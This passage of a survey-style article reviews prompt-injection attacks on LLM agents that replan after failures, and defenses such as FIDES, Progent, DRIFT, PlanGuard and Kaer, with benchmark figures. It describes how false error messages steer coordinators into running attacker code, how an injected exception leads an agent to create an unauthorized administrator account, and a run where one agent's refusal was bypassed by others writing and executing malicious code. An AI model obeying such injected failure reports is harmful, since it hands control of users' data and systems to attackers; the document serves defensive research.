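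| CaMeL | 0.0% / 0.0% | 2.0% / 1.3% | 30.5% / 33.1% | 10.7% / 14.0% |
| DRIFT | 13.3% / 4.0% | 10.0% / 14.0% | 6.3% / 5.5% | 17.3% / 23.2% |
| VIGIL | 3.3% / 2.7% | 14.7% / 12.7% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 28.3% / 19.9% |

As on AgentDyn, CaMeL completed almost no tasks under error hijacking, so its zero attack success rate is little evidence of security. Its attack success rates of 30.5% and 33.1% under runtime hijacking are more surprising, because a fixed plan should prevent added steps. Lin and colleagues do not explain these figures. Some plans may already have contained the call the attacker wanted, as could happen in some of the banking tasks that Garby and colleagues examined.

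VIGIL, their own defense, lets the agent look for a way around a failure but checks each action before carrying it out:

1. A model reads only the user's request and writes an outline of the task, with limits on what the agent may do.
2. Another model rewrites tool descriptions and feedback to remove commands and urgent language.
3. The agent proposes one or more possible actions.
4. A verifier, also a language model, checks each proposal against the limits and then asks whether the user's request really calls for it.
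5. If a proposal fails, the agent goes back and tries another. VIGIL stores approved sequences for reuse.

When Lin and colleagues removed the check in step 4 and reran the tests on Qwen3-max, the average attack success rate over all five types of tool attack rose from 8.1% to 45.1%. They did not report a separate figure for errors. Removing the rewriting in step 2 raised the average rate to 24.2%, which gives some support to the idea that commanding language matters, although the rewriting also removes other things.

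The verifier prevented most of the theft but did little to help the agent finish its tasks. With Qwen3-max, VIGIL completed 22 of the 150 tasks that contained false errors, compared with 20 for the undefended agent. Without an attack, VIGIL completed 74.5% of its tasks. An attacker who only wanted to stop the work would therefore usually have succeeded.

The rewriting could also hurt recovery from genuine failures. The model is instructed to delete specific values and suggested alternatives, and to delete a sentence when in doubt. It could therefore remove the new address from the billing service's reply along with anything hostile. The same group designed the benchmark and the defense, and reported no attacks adapted to VIGIL.

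### Hijacking the coordinator of several agents

In systems where a coordinator directs other agents, Triedman and colleagues distinguish data, the content an agent produces, from metadata, such as status reports and error messages. The coordinator uses the metadata to choose the next agent, so a false error in the metadata can redirect the whole system.

In their attack, the user asks the system to look at a web page or file whose content is written to look like an access error that running the attacker's code would fix. The agent that opens it reports this to the coordinator as an ordinary failure, and the coordinator has another agent run the code. None of the agents is malicious. The one that reports the error is a confused deputy, like the C++ unwinder in the attacks by Duta and colleagues.

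Triedman and colleagues tested the AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT frameworks with up to four models from 2024. They used three styles of error and two wordings of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times. Attacks that began on a web page succeeded in 45% to 64% of runs on average, depending on the framework and the type of coordinator. Three older injection templates succeeded in 0% to 1%. The averages are approximate, since several are lower than the mean of the model-by-model rates published beside them.

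The contrast is clearest for GPT-4o, which never ran the malicious code when the user asked for it directly but did so in 58% to 90% of runs when the code appeared to be the way to resolve an error.

However, the test does not isolate the effect of the error, because the attack also led the agents from a web page to a downloaded file, while the older templates took a simpler route. A later section covers more direct evidence, a comparison of free-text failure reports with reports limited to a fixed list.

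Calling the agents in a fixed order, which is one of AutoGen's arrangements, did not help much: the attack still succeeded in 58% of runs. The agent that runs code gets a turn in every rotation, so the attacker only has to influence what it runs. A plan with a step as broad as "run the necessary code" would have the same weakness.

Refusals by individual agents were not reliable either. In one run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program. The file-reading agent then wrote one, with a comment warning people not to execute it, and a third agent executed it.

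### Compromised planners and compromised executors

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PEAR*, compared what happens when hostile text reaches different parts of a planner–executor system. They adapted 84 user tasks from AgentDojo and let the planner revise its plan after seeing the executor's results. They then added hostile text at three points in the exchange. These are the success rates for attacks that aimed at a harmful action:

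| Where the text appeared | GPT-5-mini planner, GPT-5-nano executor | Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's initial input | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| The planner's instructions to the executor | 60.6% | 85.4% |
| The executor's report back to the planner | 76.1% | 77.9% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that a compromised planner does more damage than a compromised executor, because the planner's mistakes spread to every later subtask, while the executor's usually affect only its own. Their GPT results support this well. When they altered the models' standing instructions, attacks succeeded in 84.4% of cases through the GPT planner and 70.9% through the GPT executor. With Gemini, both figures were 85.2%, so the difference depends on the model.

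The attack in the last row of the table most closely resembles a failure report. Dong and colleagues classify it as an attack on the executor, but the planner reads the text. With the GPT models, it was nearly as effective as text in the planner's initial input, but with Gemini it was the least effective of the three.

These rates probably overstate what an outsider could do, because the experiment let the attacker write directly into the system's internal messages. The attacker also phrased the injected text as extra requirements or overriding orders, not as errors. The experiment mainly measures how a planner behaves once hostile text has reached it.

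Withholding the executor's reports from the planner would reduce task completion. Planners with memory of earlier steps completed roughly 10 to 30 percentage points more tasks in most of the combinations tested. With GPT-5 as planner and GPT-5-mini as executor, completion rose from 69.5% with no memory to 86.6% when only the planner had memory. Adding memory to the executor as well made little difference for most models.

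### Failures without end, and limits on recovery

An attacker can also do harm by keeping the agent busy. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write one program to make all their tool calls and run it in an isolated environment. If the program fails, the agent reads the error, then writes and runs a new one.

In one experiment, a plan-then-execute agent received a database tool whose description required a follow-up call that broke the connection. Every program the agent wrote followed the description and failed, so it kept regenerating its code without ever running the user's query. The contradictory description caused the loop, and the error text did not have to contain any instructions. The agent could not repair the fault because it trusted the description.

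In a separate attack that did use the error text, a tool returned a valid answer and then raised an exception containing an instruction. The agent's next program created an unauthorized administrator account before running the original query. Isolation did not prevent this, because the program used only tools the agent was allowed to call. Felendler and colleagues tested both attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and report consistent results, but give no success rates.

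They consider the exception attack one that works only against agents that regenerate code, because ordinary tool-calling agents treat exceptions as feedback that cannot change anything. The false-error results from Zhang and colleagues contradict this, since ordinary tool-calling agents often acted on instructions in error messages.

Developers usually prevent endless recovery by setting limits. Felendler and colleagues describe a workflow that ends after a set number of retries, and they also recommend timeouts and caps on computing resources. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* gets three prompts to recover from the same error. Before its developers added such limits, some reminders appeared on every turn and the agent got stuck responding to them. Woo and colleagues mention a Google plugin that also stops after three retries, but in October 2026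 they found no controlled evaluation of it or of similar tools.

A retry limit restricts how often the agent can repeat one call, but it doesn't limit replanning, and a new plan may contain new calls, each with its own retry allowance. A count that restarts with every new error also fails to limit the total number of attempts. A limit on replanning, time or cost therefore has to cover the whole task.

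Limits also reduce the number of chances an attacker gets to influence the plan. Suppose a hostile failure report succeeds with probability *p* each time the planner reads one, and the agent may replan *k* times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If three attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 4% at GPT-5's false-error rate of 1.3% and about 78% at the ten-model average of 39.2%. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a model that resists a message once will probably resist it again. But a limit on attempts is still a weak defense for a model that often obeys the first message it reads.

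When it reaches the limit, the coding agent may either carry on or ask the user for help. Carrying on is risky if the failed step was protective, as in the tests by Ma and colleagues, but stopping lets an outsider end the task by causing three failures.

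## Plan changes checked by rules, data labels or a second model

A designer can let an agent replan after a failure and still check each change before it takes effect, as VIGIL does with its verifier. The check may depend on where the data came from, what the new plan would permit, or whether the change fits the user's task. The published defenses also differ in how much outside text reaches the planner and in who or what makes the final decision on a change.

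### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that calls its planner again after every step, so the planner can respond to a failure as soon as it happens. FIDES puts two labels on every piece of data. One marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. Combined data keeps the restrictions of all its sources, so a summary of two emails is untrusted if either email is, and only people allowed to read both emails may read the summary.

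The planner's conversation is labeled too. Once it contains untrusted text, every later decision counts as untrusted. Software checks the labels before each tool call. A consequential action, such as a bank transfer, must be decided on while the conversation is still trusted. A tool that sends data out may instead require that every recipient has permission to read the data.

With these rules alone, opening one email would block most of the remaining work, so FIDES hides some content from the planner. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the labels of each field with those of the conversation. If a field would make the conversation less trusted, FIDES stores it as a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents, for example to send the user three emails as a Slack message.

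When the next step depends on the hidden content, the planner can open the variable, which makes the conversation untrusted for the rest of the task. It can instead ask a quarantined model a question about the content and limit the answer to yes or no, or to a few listed options. A rule may let the planner act on such an answer, because a yes or no carries only one bit of outside influence.

After a failed step, the first option would let the planner read the whole error message and replan freely, but would then block it from making a payment. The second would let the planner learn that an address has moved without reading the message.

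Costa and colleagues also define which tasks need such decisions. Let *S*(*d*) be the set of call sequences that solve a task when the agent's surroundings contain the data *d*. The task is data-independent if one sequence works for all possible data:

⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible *d*.

The billing task fails this test because the old address works in one case and the new one in the other. By their count, more than 40% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks are data-dependent, compared with at most 10% of its travel and office tasks.

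The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed without attacks.

| Planner | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Labels and rules, nothing hidden | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES completed an average of 50% of the tasks across the four areas, 8 percentage points more than the planner that had the same rules but hid nothing. The undefended planner completed 84%. Many of the lost banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file made the conversation untrusted, and the rules then blocked the payment, as intended. FIDES's advantage over the planner that hid nothing grew to 16 points with o1, a stronger reasoning model.

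No attack succeeded against FIDES with its rules on, whereas 152 succeeded against the undefended planner. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues rejected them after inspecting the runs. With the rules off, 21 attacks succeeded, because nothing stopped the planner from opening hidden text and acting on it. The rules therefore provide the guarantee, while hiding content mainly preserves utility.

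Two choices in the setup limit what these results show about replanning. Costa and colleagues marked every field that an AgentDojo attack targets as untrusted, so the labels could not miss an attack, though labels in a real system might. The researchers also left out the restricted answers, which most of the tasks did not need, so the tests do not cover the feature that would matter most after a failure.

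### A planner that knows the rules

FIDES does not give its planner the rules that apply to it, so the planner may open a variable needlessly and lose permission to finish the task. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, February 2026) introduces Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES that gives the planner the rule for each tool and the label of its own conversation. Before opening a variable, the planner must explain why and list the calls it intends to make afterward.

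The planner can also choose when to involve the user. Suppose an email lists ten chores, each requiring a consequential action. If the planner opens the email directly, the user has to approve ten calls. The planner can instead ask the user to endorse the email, which relabels the text as trusted and lets the agent do all ten chores after one question. If no consequential action will follow, the planner can open the email without asking.

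With OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that asked before every consequential call. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals across the completed tasks, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

On WASP, the benchmark for web agents, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. But the user tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post. The planner could do both without opening any hidden text, and neither task tests recovery from a failure.

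### Redaction and narrow releases

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) presents PFI, a defense that also keeps untrusted data away from the main planner. PFI isolates the part of the agent that processes this data and adds guardrails against privilege escalation, in which outside text gains powers that should belong to the user. According to Xiang and colleagues, PFI replaces tool responses with placeholders before they reach the model that chooses the next action. Kolluri and colleagues write that it prompts the user to authorize any use of untrusted data in a tool call or planning decision.

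Kim and colleagues report that PFI mitigates these attacks and preserves utility. Xiang and colleagues object that a model may struggle to act on redacted feedback, which they say the PFI paper acknowledges. They also object that some tasks need the information PFI removes. In the billing case, a placeholder would show the planner that the service had replied, but not that the address had changed.

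A more selective approach lets untrusted text supply one value for one purpose. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes CXI, a gate that checks each action just before it runs. A log from a failed software build may supply the path of the file to repair if trusted code validates the path first. CXI does not let the log determine the tool, mark a change as approved or raise the number of retries. Each call also needs its own authorization, so hostile text cannot trigger a retry by itself. The agent safely completed 231 of 400 coding tasks, and Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorized action passing the gate. The gate does not assess whether a permitted repair is good.

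### Permissions that cannot grow unnoticed

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent read everything but restricts what it may do. Its policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments, such as "post to Slack, but only to Alice". Software blocks any call that no rule allows and tells the agent why, so it can try something else. A model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes updates as results arrive.

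Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. Progent applies a new policy *P*′ automatically if it permits nothing new, that is, if *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*). Any other update needs approval. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, makes the comparison, so persuasive text cannot change the outcome. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can only shrink or stay the same:

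*A*(*P*₀) ⊇ *A*(*P*₁) ⊇ *A*(*P*₂) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. In their example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the model proposes adding tools to read email and post to Slack, an expansion that needs approval. Once the agent has the user's Slack name, Progent automatically narrows the posting rule to that name. One of the recent emails contains a hostile instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the model follows it and proposes allowing the forwarding, the solver flags the change as another expansion.

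The solver cannot distinguish the useful expansion from the hostile one, since both would add permissions because of email content. The approver the operator has configured decides, whether that is a person, a set of rules for each tool, or an automatic yes or no.

Xiang and colleagues criticized Progent in March 2026 for feeding unrestricted outside text to the model that updates the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes a similar objection and proposes that a separate, isolated model evaluate the updates. The May 2026 version of *Progent* in effect answers both objections, because a deceived model can still propose a dangerous update but cannot apply it without approval. Before the model receives the tool's result, Progent also decides whether an update might be needed.

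On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues approved every policy expansion automatically in this test, to imitate a careless user, so the 1.0% does not measure how much protection approval adds. It suggests that the model rarely proposed a harmful expansion in response to the benchmark's fixed attacks. The initial policy without updates reduced the rate to 2.5%. Updates can also tighten a policy, which may explain the further drop to 1.0%.

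Only 6% of the updates needed approval, but the share would probably be higher on tasks that require a change of plan, such as those in AgentDyn. Progent completed very few of the AgentDyn tasks.

### A second model as the judge

DRIFT starts with a plan and lets the agent depart from it. In the design by Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, a planner reads only the user's request and writes the expected sequence of tools, with a checklist for the arguments of each call. When the agent proposes a tool outside that sequence, the response depends on what the tool does:

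- DRIFT allows tools that only read data.
- For tools that change data or affect other people, a model judges whether the call fits the user's intent. If it does, DRIFT adds the call to the plan.
- If the model rejects the call, DRIFT asks the user. The tests treated this as a refusal.

Another model, the isolator, examines each tool result and masks instructions that conflict with the user's request before the agent reads them.

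Li and colleagues added these parts one at a time in tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, providing one of the few direct measurements of how much security an agent loses when it is made more flexible.

| Setup | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 63.55% | 48.27% | 30.67% |
| Fixed plan | 43.22% | 36.17% | 2.14% |
| Plan that can change | 58.48% | 45.82% | 5.41% |
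| Plan that can change, with masking | 57.29% | 50.93% | 1.35% |
| Masking alone | 61.49% | 50.09% | 8.96% |

Letting the plan change recovered about three quarters of the lost utility but made attacks two and a half times as likely to succeed. Masking reduced the attack success rate to below its level with a fixed plan, at least for the benchmark's fixed attack. Most of the attacks that still succeeded were in banking, where a plan often already contains the payment tool an attacker wants. Flexibility helped more on longer tasks, because the task success rate with a fixed plan dropped sharply once a task needed three or more calls.

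Xiang and colleagues accept that masking makes the judge harder to reach, but argue that an attacker who adapts to DRIFT may still steer the agent's actions and mislead the judge. This is partly self-criticism, since the two papers share an author. Li and colleagues tested attacks aimed at the isolator, and the success rate rose only from 1.35% to about 2%. AutoDojo's rewritten attacks had a larger effect.

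Automatically approving read-only actions may also be a weakness. A web request that only reads a page can still leak data through the URL, and the page may contain more hostile text.

*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) leaves the agent as it is and compares its actions with a reference plan. An isolated planner writes this plan using only the user's request and the tool descriptions. PlanGuard allows calls that match the plan exactly and blocks calls to tools that are not in the plan. If the tool matches but the arguments differ, a model decides whether the difference is harmless.

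Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 injection cases, using DeepSeek-V3.2. They told the agent to obey any command in a tool result, so that any resistance to injection would not hide the defense's effect. The attack success rate fell from 72.8% to 0%. The exact-match rules alone achieved this, but they also blocked 27% to 38% of harmless cases, depending on the type of task. Adding the model check reduced the false alarm rate to 1.49% overall.

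PlanGuard allows less replanning than one might infer from these numbers. The reference plan never changes, so an agent cannot use a new tool after a failure. The planner also cannot know the right arguments if they are in outside data. Gong and Deng acknowledge that for "Pay the bill in the email", PlanGuard can confirm that the user wants a payment but not who should receive it. The judging model also reads the agent's explanation for its action, which hostile text may have influenced. Gong and Deng argue that deceiving this model would be difficult in practice, but they did not test an adapted attack.

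### Showing the judge only the change

Xiang and colleagues take three positions on how to build such systems. The first is that agents need to replan, as in the billing example, and their policies have to change too. For example, when a service crashes only in production, a coding agent may discover that it needs a log file outside the folders its first policy allowed, and after reading the log, it may need still more files.

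They argue that some security decisions require a model. A program can easily enforce "never write outside this folder", but whether a new step serves the user's purpose depends on what the step means. They accept that using a model rules out a complete guarantee, and aim instead to make easy attacks fail and successful ones require substantial resources. They compare this to employing a human assistant, who can still fall for a good phishing email.

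To make the model harder to deceive, they would give it a structured record of the steps so far and the proposed change, but not the web page or error message that prompted the change. The model would decide only whether to accept the change. They criticize AgentArmor, a defense that tracks data through an agent's actions, for giving its judge the raw text.

The third position is that some questions have no correct answer without the user's input. "Summarize my urgent emails" could mean emails with a deadline or with a certain label, and even a perfect model could not determine which the user meant.

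The billing example shows why a second model could help. A rule can check that the old and new addresses belong to the same company, but it cannot easily check whether the new one returns the sales data the user wanted or adds a risky new source. FIDES could keep the new address hidden and pass it straight to the request tool, but its labels would not show whether the address is correct. Progent would flag the change as an expansion if the policy allowed only the old address. DRIFT would probably allow the request, because fetching invoices only reads data.

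Under the proposal by Xiang and colleagues, the judge might receive a record like this:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| User's request | Plot last week's sales from the billing service |
| Failed step | Request to /v1/invoices, status 410 |
| Proposed change | Request /v2/invoices/search instead |
| Source of the new address | Documentation page on the billing company's site |
| Other changes | New code to interpret the reply |

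The judge could reasonably accept this change and reject one that sent the request to an unrelated company. It would be less likely to catch a false address on the correct site, because it has no independent list of the site's real functions.

If a model turns the documentation page into the record, hostile text on the page can make it produce a false but well-formed entry, as in branch steering. As a safeguard, Xiang and colleagues suggest having a model write a small checking program for each step. If the step is to extract a company's revenue from a web page, the program might accept only a number from the correct table cell. For the billing service, it might accept only an address on the company's own site.

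They also suggest that the agent predict, before opening a source, whether it should contain instructions. A documentation page should, but a list of invoices should not, so the agent could reject any instruction it finds in the invoices. The position paper reports no experiments, so it is not yet known how often such a judge would make mistakes.

### Attacks adapted to the defense

Most of the results above come from attacks that existed before the defense. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that such results are weak evidence. They cite twelve earlier defenses that relied on training models or filtering text. Most had reported almost no successful attacks, but attackers who knew how the defenses worked then broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

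In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with an attack adapted to it. The attack targeted the model that updates the policy and tried to make the harmful action seem a necessary part of the task. Both the agent and the updating model were Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and Progent was free to expand its policy. These are averages over three runs on part of AgentDojo:

| Condition | Attack success rate | Utility under attack |
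|---|---|---|
| No defense, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adapted attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adapted attack did worse than the standard one, probably because its milder wording was less persuasive to the agent. This agrees with the 0.5% to 4.2% that Shi and colleagues found in their adaptive tests with GPT-4o. But the new test used one handwritten attack, a weak model and only eight user tasks in each of three areas. In one area, no attack succeeded even without a defense. A software-optimized attack, or one that used only permitted tools, might do better. Progent made about 15 times as many model calls per task as the undefended agent.

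Narisetty and colleagues compared the other defenses without testing them. They identify the initial labels as the weak point of FIDES, because its deployed form treats unlabeled data as trusted. For CaMeL, they point to two leaks that its designers demonstrated, one of them through exceptions. They consider it plausible that fixed rules are harder to defeat than a filter for hostile text, but their results do not establish this.

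Narisetty and colleagues also cite tests of repeated attempts against an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding environments. Adaptive attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%, so the model's resistance partly carried over from one attempt to the next.

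### When to ask a person

Approval is most useful when the answer depends on something only the user knows. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that opens a bug report and finds a script for reproducing the fault. Running the script seems to be part of the job, but it may execute an attacker's code. The user or the user's organization should decide whether to take that risk. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking such questions at the start of a task where possible, and learning the user's preferences over time so that the agent can ask less often.

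User approval works badly as a general safeguard because frequent prompts lead to what Kolluri and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. GitHub Copilot Chat asks before every tool call that does more than read. FIDES and Prudentia use data labels to limit these prompts to calls that the rules cannot clear.

Their counts probably understate the burden on a real user because they include only completed tasks. In most failed runs, the agent kept proposing actions that broke the rules, and a user would have seen those requests too. The experiments also involved no people and assumed that a user would approve every legitimate request and stop every hostile one. They therefore measure how often an agent would ask for approval, but not how accurately people would respond.

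Asking the user for approval less often can also make each approval more consequential. If a user endorses an email with ten chores and one of them is hostile, the rules will treat all ten as trusted. Ten separate approvals would give the user a chance to notice the hostile one, though the user might not have the patience to check each chore. Endorsing a whole failure report would likewise make any instruction in it trusted, while approving one new address would not.

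The wording of the question also matters because an attacker may be able to influence it. Kolluri and colleagues recommend that prompts show where the data came from and whether it is trusted, using labels that attackers cannot alter, but they leave the design to future work. In the billing case, the agent could show the old and new addresses and the page where it found the new one. A user who only wanted a sales chart may still not know whether the address is right.

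## Failure reports limited to a fixed list

The structured record that Xiang and colleagues propose keeps raw text away from the judge, but in the billing example it still contains an address copied from a web page. Other researchers have tried a stricter rule that limits an agent's failure reports to reasons from a list the designers wrote in advance. The planner then learns what kind of failure occurred and has to work out the repair itself.

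### Categories and numbers instead of sentences

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) described a forerunner of CaMeL's division between two models. The privileged model, which can use tools, must never receive the quarantined model's output unless the quarantined model is only sorting text into a fixed set of categories. In that case, ordinary software can check that the output is one of the categories and pass it on.

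Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use the same principle for an agent that collects this month's invoices. An isolated model reads each file and returns only yes or no. An attacker can still get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could do that anyway by planting a real invoice.

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) extended the exception to whole numbers, decimals and short collections of permitted values. They built three agents this way and compared each with an undefended version.

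| Agent | Model | Utility, undefended | Utility, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Scheduling meetings | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

The shopping and scheduling agents lost no utility because they needed little from the outside text. The quarantined model turned each product review into two scores from 0 to 10, and each email about a meeting into a list of time slots.

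Bug fixing is closer to replanning, since a bug report describes a failure. The quarantined model chose the type of bug and the expected size of the repair from lists, and gave the relevant file and line numbers. A planner that had not read the report then wrote three repair plans. A judging model read the report but could return only the number of the best plan. Despite this detail, the agent fixed a third fewer bugs, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the loss of information in the reports' wording.

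They also point out that typed values do not prevent deception. A dishonest review can still earn a 10, and a false bug report can send the agent to the wrong file. The format must also suit the task, and the one for bug reports took considerable testing.

### How Kaer repairs a plan

Mallick and colleagues applied the idea to replanning in Kaer, where a trusted orchestrator and planner direct a team of untrusted helper agents. A registry lists each agent *A*'s capabilities *C*(*A*), such as reading files, and the set *R*(*A*) of agents that may receive its output. The user submits a task *T* and the capabilities *C*(*T*) that the task may use.

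A plan is a sequence of subtasks *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ. Subtask *S*ⱼ has an agent *A*ⱼ, an instruction, a set *G*ⱼ of capabilities that the agent may use for it, and any earlier outputs that it needs. The plan is valid if every subtask meets four conditions:

| Condition | In words |
|---|---|
| (a) *G*ⱼ ⊆ *C*(*A*ⱼ) | The agent offers every capability that the subtask grants it. |
| (b) *G*ⱼ ⊆ *C*(*T*) | The user allows every one of those capabilities for this task. |
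| (c) *A*ⱼ ∈ *R*(*A*ᵢ) whenever *S*ⱼ uses the output of *S*ᵢ | An agent receives another agent's output only if the registry permits it. |
| (d) if *j* < *n*, some later subtask uses the output of *S*ⱼ | Every subtask except the last contributes to a later one. |

The orchestrator checks these conditions before it runs the first plan, which the planner keeps as short as possible. After that, a failure leads to the following steps:

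1. The agent reports one or more conditions from the fixed list. It may add a progress report in its own words, but the orchestrator shows this only to the same agent, if that agent gets to try the subtask again.
2. A gateway that handles every tool call adds any conditions it has recorded itself, such as a blocked call or a missing answer.
3. The planner receives these conditions with the user's task, the registry, the current plan and the earlier repairs. It sees no output, progress report or other text from any agent.
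4. The planner proposes a repair made up of seven kinds of change. It can run a subtask again, rewrite its instruction, change its capabilities, give it to another agent, insert a subtask, remove one, or change which earlier outputs a subtask receives. These changes may affect only the failed subtask and later ones.
5. The orchestrator applies the repair to a copy of the plan and checks the four conditions again. If a subtask would need a capability outside *C*(*T*), the user must approve it for that subtask and agent.
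6. If the new plan is valid, it replaces the old one. A fixed budget limits how many failures the planner may repair in one task. When the budget runs out, the task ends without a result.

The list has 13 conditions. Mallick and colleagues derived them from a taxonomy that sorts 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent frameworks into 14 kinds of failure, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes it. They added conditions for failed tools and missing answers. Each condition comes with suggested repairs, which the planner may ignore. For example:

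| Condition | Meaning | First suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint transient fault | A tool failed temporarily, for example because of a timeout. | Run the subtask again. |
| Directive incorrect | Something named in the instruction, such as a source or label, is wrong or does not exist. | Rewrite the instruction. |
| Capability not granted | The subtask needs an operation that the agent may not perform. | Change the capabilities. |
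| Input artifact absent | A file or earlier result is missing. | Connect the subtask that produces it. |
| Information not found | The agent searched the sources it can reach without success. | Narrow the search or name another source. |

The seven kinds of change do not limit the plan much by themselves, because the planner could remove every unfinished step and insert new ones. The validity conditions limit capabilities and data flow, but a permitted capability can still do harm. For example, a plan that tells a database agent to delete a collection is valid if the user has allowed changes to the database. To avoid such instructions, Kaer relies on hostile text never reaching the planner.

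### How much a report can convey

A simple calculation, which is this reference's own, shows how little an agent can tell the planner. The agent can report 12 of the 13 conditions, because only the gateway can record that an agent gave no answer. It may combine the 12 in any way, and repeating one makes no difference. That allows 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 different failure reports. Counting success as one more option gives 4,096, so a single report carries at most

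log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits.

Staying silent until the timeout adds another option, which barely changes the result. A free-text report of 500 plain characters, at seven bits each, can hold 3,500 bits. Costa and colleagues similarly rank types of answer by how much information each can hold, from yes or no up to free text.

The bound does not show whether a report is true. It also does not measure harm, since one well-chosen condition may be enough to get the repair an attacker wants. Measuring coarse-grained CFI by counting permitted jumps had the same weakness. An agent that fails *r* times can send up to 12*r* bits, and several malicious agents can each do this. An agent may also affect the plan by choosing when to fail. Most importantly, the bound covers only what reaches the planner, while successful outputs still pass between agents as free text.

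By this calculation, each report leads to one of roughly 4,096 possible continuations. These resemble prepared branches, except that the planner writes a continuation only when a failure requires it. A false report is then a kind of branch steering. If the planner always gave the same answer to the same input, the order of subtasks would depend only on trusted information and the reports that selected a branch. That is close to control-flow integrity as Peters-Gill and colleagues define it, but their definition concerns tool calls. Kaer's helpers choose tool calls while reading outside data, so the system as a whole lacks this property.

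### Repairing the billing task without seeing the new address

In the billing example, the agent that requests the invoices would see the 410 response and could report "directive incorrect", because the address in its instruction no longer exists. The planner would know that some detail of the instruction was wrong, but not which one or what should replace it.

The planner could still rewrite the instruction to tell the agent to find the current address in the service's documentation and request the invoices from that address. If the billing agent cannot read web pages, the planner could add a subtask for an agent that can, and connect its output to the billing request. The new address would then pass from one agent to the other without the planner seeing it. The registry would have to permit that flow, and the user would have to approve web access if the task did not already include it.

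Kaer could therefore probably produce the chart, using the same repair a planner might have prepared in advance. It would have more trouble if, according to the documentation, sales figures now came from a separate reporting service. No condition on the list can identify that service, so the planner would have to guess where to send the next step. A false address on the documentation page would reach the billing agent as ordinary data, because the gateway does not inspect the arguments of permitted calls.

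### Results on the Cintra benchmark

Mallick and colleagues built a benchmark called Cintra to test attacks on replanning. Each of its 14 tasks contains an obstacle that the user's request does not mention. Five involve an unreliable agent or tool, such as an online shop that limits how fast one client may request prices. In another five, the necessary steps become clear only during the work, as when each repair to a failing software build exposes the next error. The other four involve data in an unknown place or format, such as a revenue figure that appears only on a company's page for investors.

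There are also 14 attacker goals, including running a script that sends files to an outside address, locking a database, and making the orchestrator leave out an agent that the task needs. In every attack, the agent that reads files is malicious. On each model, every system attempted each task five times without an attacker, for 70 trials. It also attempted each of 164 suitable combinations of task and goal five times with an attacker, for 820 trials.

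*Magentic-One* (2024) describes a team of agents under an orchestrator that reads their conversation after every step. The orchestrator checks whether the task is finished and whether the team is making progress, then chooses which agent acts next and tells it what to do. If the team stalls more than twice, the orchestrator reviews what went wrong and rewrites the plan. An agent's text can influence all of these decisions, and the system has no defense against hostile instructions.

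ControlValve comes from Jha, Triedman and colleagues, whose group had earlier hijacked coordinators with false errors. As Mallick and colleagues describe it, ControlValve adds two checks to the Magentic-One orchestrator: a grammar that defines which agents may follow which, and a set of model-written rules about the instructions each agent may receive. It derives both from the task before any agent runs. When a call breaks a rule, the orchestrator must find another agent within the permitted order.

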